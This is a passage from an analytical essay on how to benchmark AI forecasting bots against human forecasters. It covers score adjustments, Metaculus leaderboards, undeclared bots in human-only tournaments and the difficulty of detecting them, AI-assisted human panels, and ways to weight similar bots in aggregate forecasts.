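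The adjustment is still much better than comparing raw scores. In the Institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted Brier score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores and 0.81 for peer scores. However, Dominus found a flaw in the treatment of market questions. When the market's Brier score rises, the average forecaster's rises by only about two-thirds as much, so subtracting the full amount favours forecasters who got harder questions. Correcting for the mix of questions hardly affected the superforecasters, whose score relative to the market moved from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

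Testing many systems against one fixed human score creates another risk. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that, with enough attempts, a system will pass that score by chance. Retesting the winning system on new questions would guard against this.

The Institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects that another one-off round would only delay the problem. This is true, but a new round every year or two would keep the chain of models short and cost much less than a permanent panel.

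### Fixing the scale to one model

Metaculus's continuing leaderboard fixes its zero at GPT-4o, so it doesn't need a human crowd to set its scale. It calculates each model's skill from head-to-head results. Simple bots are cheap to run, and new entrants can't shift the zero as they can with a peer score. *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, by Metaculus, shows a leaderboard with a highest figure of 36, which Astral Codex Ten gives as the score of the top Pros. Metaculus (2026) put the best model about 16 points behind the Pros. This gap is much wider than in the spring tournament because the leaderboard tests single models with a plain prompt, rather than a team of the best bots with their own scaffolds.

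A reference model doesn't stay the same in practice. GPT-4o's knowledge gets further out of date each month, and Metaculus counts a model's forecasts only for a year after its first forecast. GPT-4o was already competing in 2024, so under this rule the newest models can be compared with it only indirectly, through the models in between. A developer can also withdraw a model from service. The platform could avoid this by running an open model itself, but that model's knowledge would still go out of date.

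The fixed zero also doesn't make the human scores independent of AI. Metaculus calculates the human lines on its chart from a running average of questions that both people and bots answered, and says these lines may move. If the Pros rose from 36 to 40, the scale would not show whether they had become better forecasters or started using better chatbots.

### Scoring without a crowd

The Brier score and Metaculus's baseline score need no benchmark, so bots in the crowd can't distort them. The baseline score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for complete confidence in the right answer. Scores like these can show whether events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time, or which of two bots did better on the same questions. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a bot's forecasts are reliable.

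Baseline scores are misleading when the questions change. The top bots' score fell from 62 to 29 between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, which Metaculus attributes to harder questions rather than worse bots. This is plausible because a perfect forecaster would average about 63 on events with a true chance of 93%, but only 28 on events with a true chance of 80%. The top-bot team had also shrunk from nine bots to one. Its score against the panel of Pros changed only from −11.3 to −8.9, so without that comparison the bots would have seemed to be getting much worse.

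### Undeclared bots and copied answers

Labels work only if account owners are honest. In the Metaculus Cup, where only people can win prizes, a bot's owner has a financial reason to enter it as a person. A platform could look for accounts that forecast at all hours or answer dozens of questions within minutes, but an owner can program a bot to work at a human pace.

A platform could also run popular models on its own questions and look for accounts whose forecasts match theirs. But a match isn't proof of copying, as Dominus points out about forecasts that resemble market prices. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. On questions like these, a careful person and a chatbot may both answer 2%.

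Unusual mistakes are better evidence that a forecast came from a bot. In 2024, one Metaculus bot gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would stop being the Democratic candidate for vice president by October 1, because it did not understand that he was already the candidate. A supposedly human account with the same forecast would be worth investigating. But anyone who reads a chatbot's answer before copying it would probably notice such an error, and better models make fewer of them.

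Even a fairly accurate test for bots would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are undeclared bots, and a test catches 45 of them but also flags 5% of the people. It would flag about 48 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts would belong to people. The platform could leave flagged accounts out of the benchmark without banning them, but this would remove people who happen to forecast like the models, making human and AI errors look less alike than they are.

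A platform can use identity checks to limit each person to one account, which stops someone from entering a hundred copies of the same bot, but it still can't tell whether the account's owner made the forecasts. The checks also cost money and may shrink the human crowd by discouraging casual forecasters who prefer to stay anonymous.

### Should a human panel use AI?

Stricter control would require a supervised panel. The forecasters could work in a monitored room, or on computers that block chatbots and AI-written search summaries. The Pros' current schedule would be hard to supervise because they have three days for each question and can return to it whenever they like. Shorter sessions would be easier to supervise but would leave less time for research. Organisers could instead give people and bots the same packet of documents, which would test how well they interpret evidence but not how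 well they find it.

People who forecast without AI also no longer work the way the best forecasters do. Telling the Future reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, and the Pros do too. Good Judgment uses AI throughout its work and keeps people involved in its forecasts for clients. Experts who now rely on these tools might do worse without them than they did before the tools existed.

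The right panel depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding whether to replace its forecasting team with a bot should compare the bot with the team as it works now, including its use of AI. A researcher who wants to know whether AI has overtaken unaided human judgement needs a panel without AI. If only the assisted panel exists, a tie between it and the bot could mean that AI has matched human judgement, or that both sides are largely submitting a model's forecast.

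Metaculus could test both by randomly assigning half of its Pros to work without AI on each question and swapping the groups on the next. The groups would need separate comment sections to keep chatbots' arguments from spreading between them. The difference between the groups' forecasts would show how much AI changes the human benchmark. Each group would have only five people. Without full supervision, the organisers would also have to trust the Pros not to use AI when told not to, though a small group of paid experts with reputations to protect is easier to trust than thousands of anonymous users.

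### Is a human benchmark still worth keeping?

Someone using a forecast to plan a budget has little reason to care whether a person or a bot made it. If a mixed crowd is more accurate, removing the bots makes the forecast worse. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters are already at least as good as the best people and far more convenient than a hired team. Metaculus thinks the next obstacle for AI forecasting is less improving its accuracy than fitting it into useful products.

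Paying for human panels will be harder to justify if bots start beating the Pros by a wide margin season after season. Another panel would then add little, and developers could compare their bots with each other and with outcomes. The published results don't yet show such a lead. In spring 2026 the panel and the bots were too close to tell which was better, and a good human benchmark is most informative when the two are that close.

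An AI lead on ordinary questions might also not extend to other kinds. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI was significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. Experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these. Metaculus found no published test of bots using an organisation's private documents to forecast internal questions, such as whether a project will finish on time. It would make sense to move human panels to conditional and internal questions as AI's lead on ordinary ones becomes clear.

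However, humans are a poor benchmark on some questions. Top human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, according to Astral Codex Ten. A bot could beat people on such questions and still be badly wrong, so its developer should also check its forecasts against outcomes.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one aggregate for two purposes. To inform decisions, a platform should publish its most accurate forecast, giving bots as much weight as their record justifies. It should test AI against a human forecast that bots have influenced as little as possible, even if that forecast is less accurate. The human forecast can cover just a sample of questions, as the Pro panel does, so bots can stay on the rest of the site.

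### Publishing what is in the crowd

A platform that combines human and bot forecasts could publish the bots' share of the total weight alongside the aggregate, after any adjustment for recency. For past questions, it could also publish the average error correlation among people, among bots and between the two groups. It should calculate these correlations separately for questions that resolved Yes and No, so that the shared outcome doesn't inflate them. It could do all this without revealing anyone's individual forecasts.

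It could also count similar bots as one forecaster. For Alex, Bailey, Cedar and the two bots, this would leave four forecasts, with a median of 67.5% instead of 75%. Metaculus already does something similar with tournament questions. If it asked 100 identical questions, it would give each a weight of 1/100. For a group of N logically related questions, each gets this weight:

log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

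Metaculus designed a formula that reduces the combined weight of related questions, so that three count as 1.5 and 64 count as about 6. A platform could try the same formula on bots. In the earlier example with 65 Metaculus bots and 54 people, the bots had 55% of the weight. The formula would reduce this to about 10%, and counting all the bots as one forecaster would reduce it to just under 2%.

Deciding which bots belong together is hard because owners may not say which base models they use, and many bots combine several. Grouping bots by how closely their past errors match would avoid relying on owners' disclosures, but it needs many resolved questions. The platform could put all new bots in one group until they have a record, which would also stop an owner from gaining influence by opening more accounts. These weights would limit the influence of similar bots, but they could make the aggregate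 less accurate if the bots are much better than the people. Even with a small weight, bots would still affect the aggregate, so a researcher testing AI should still use the human-only version.
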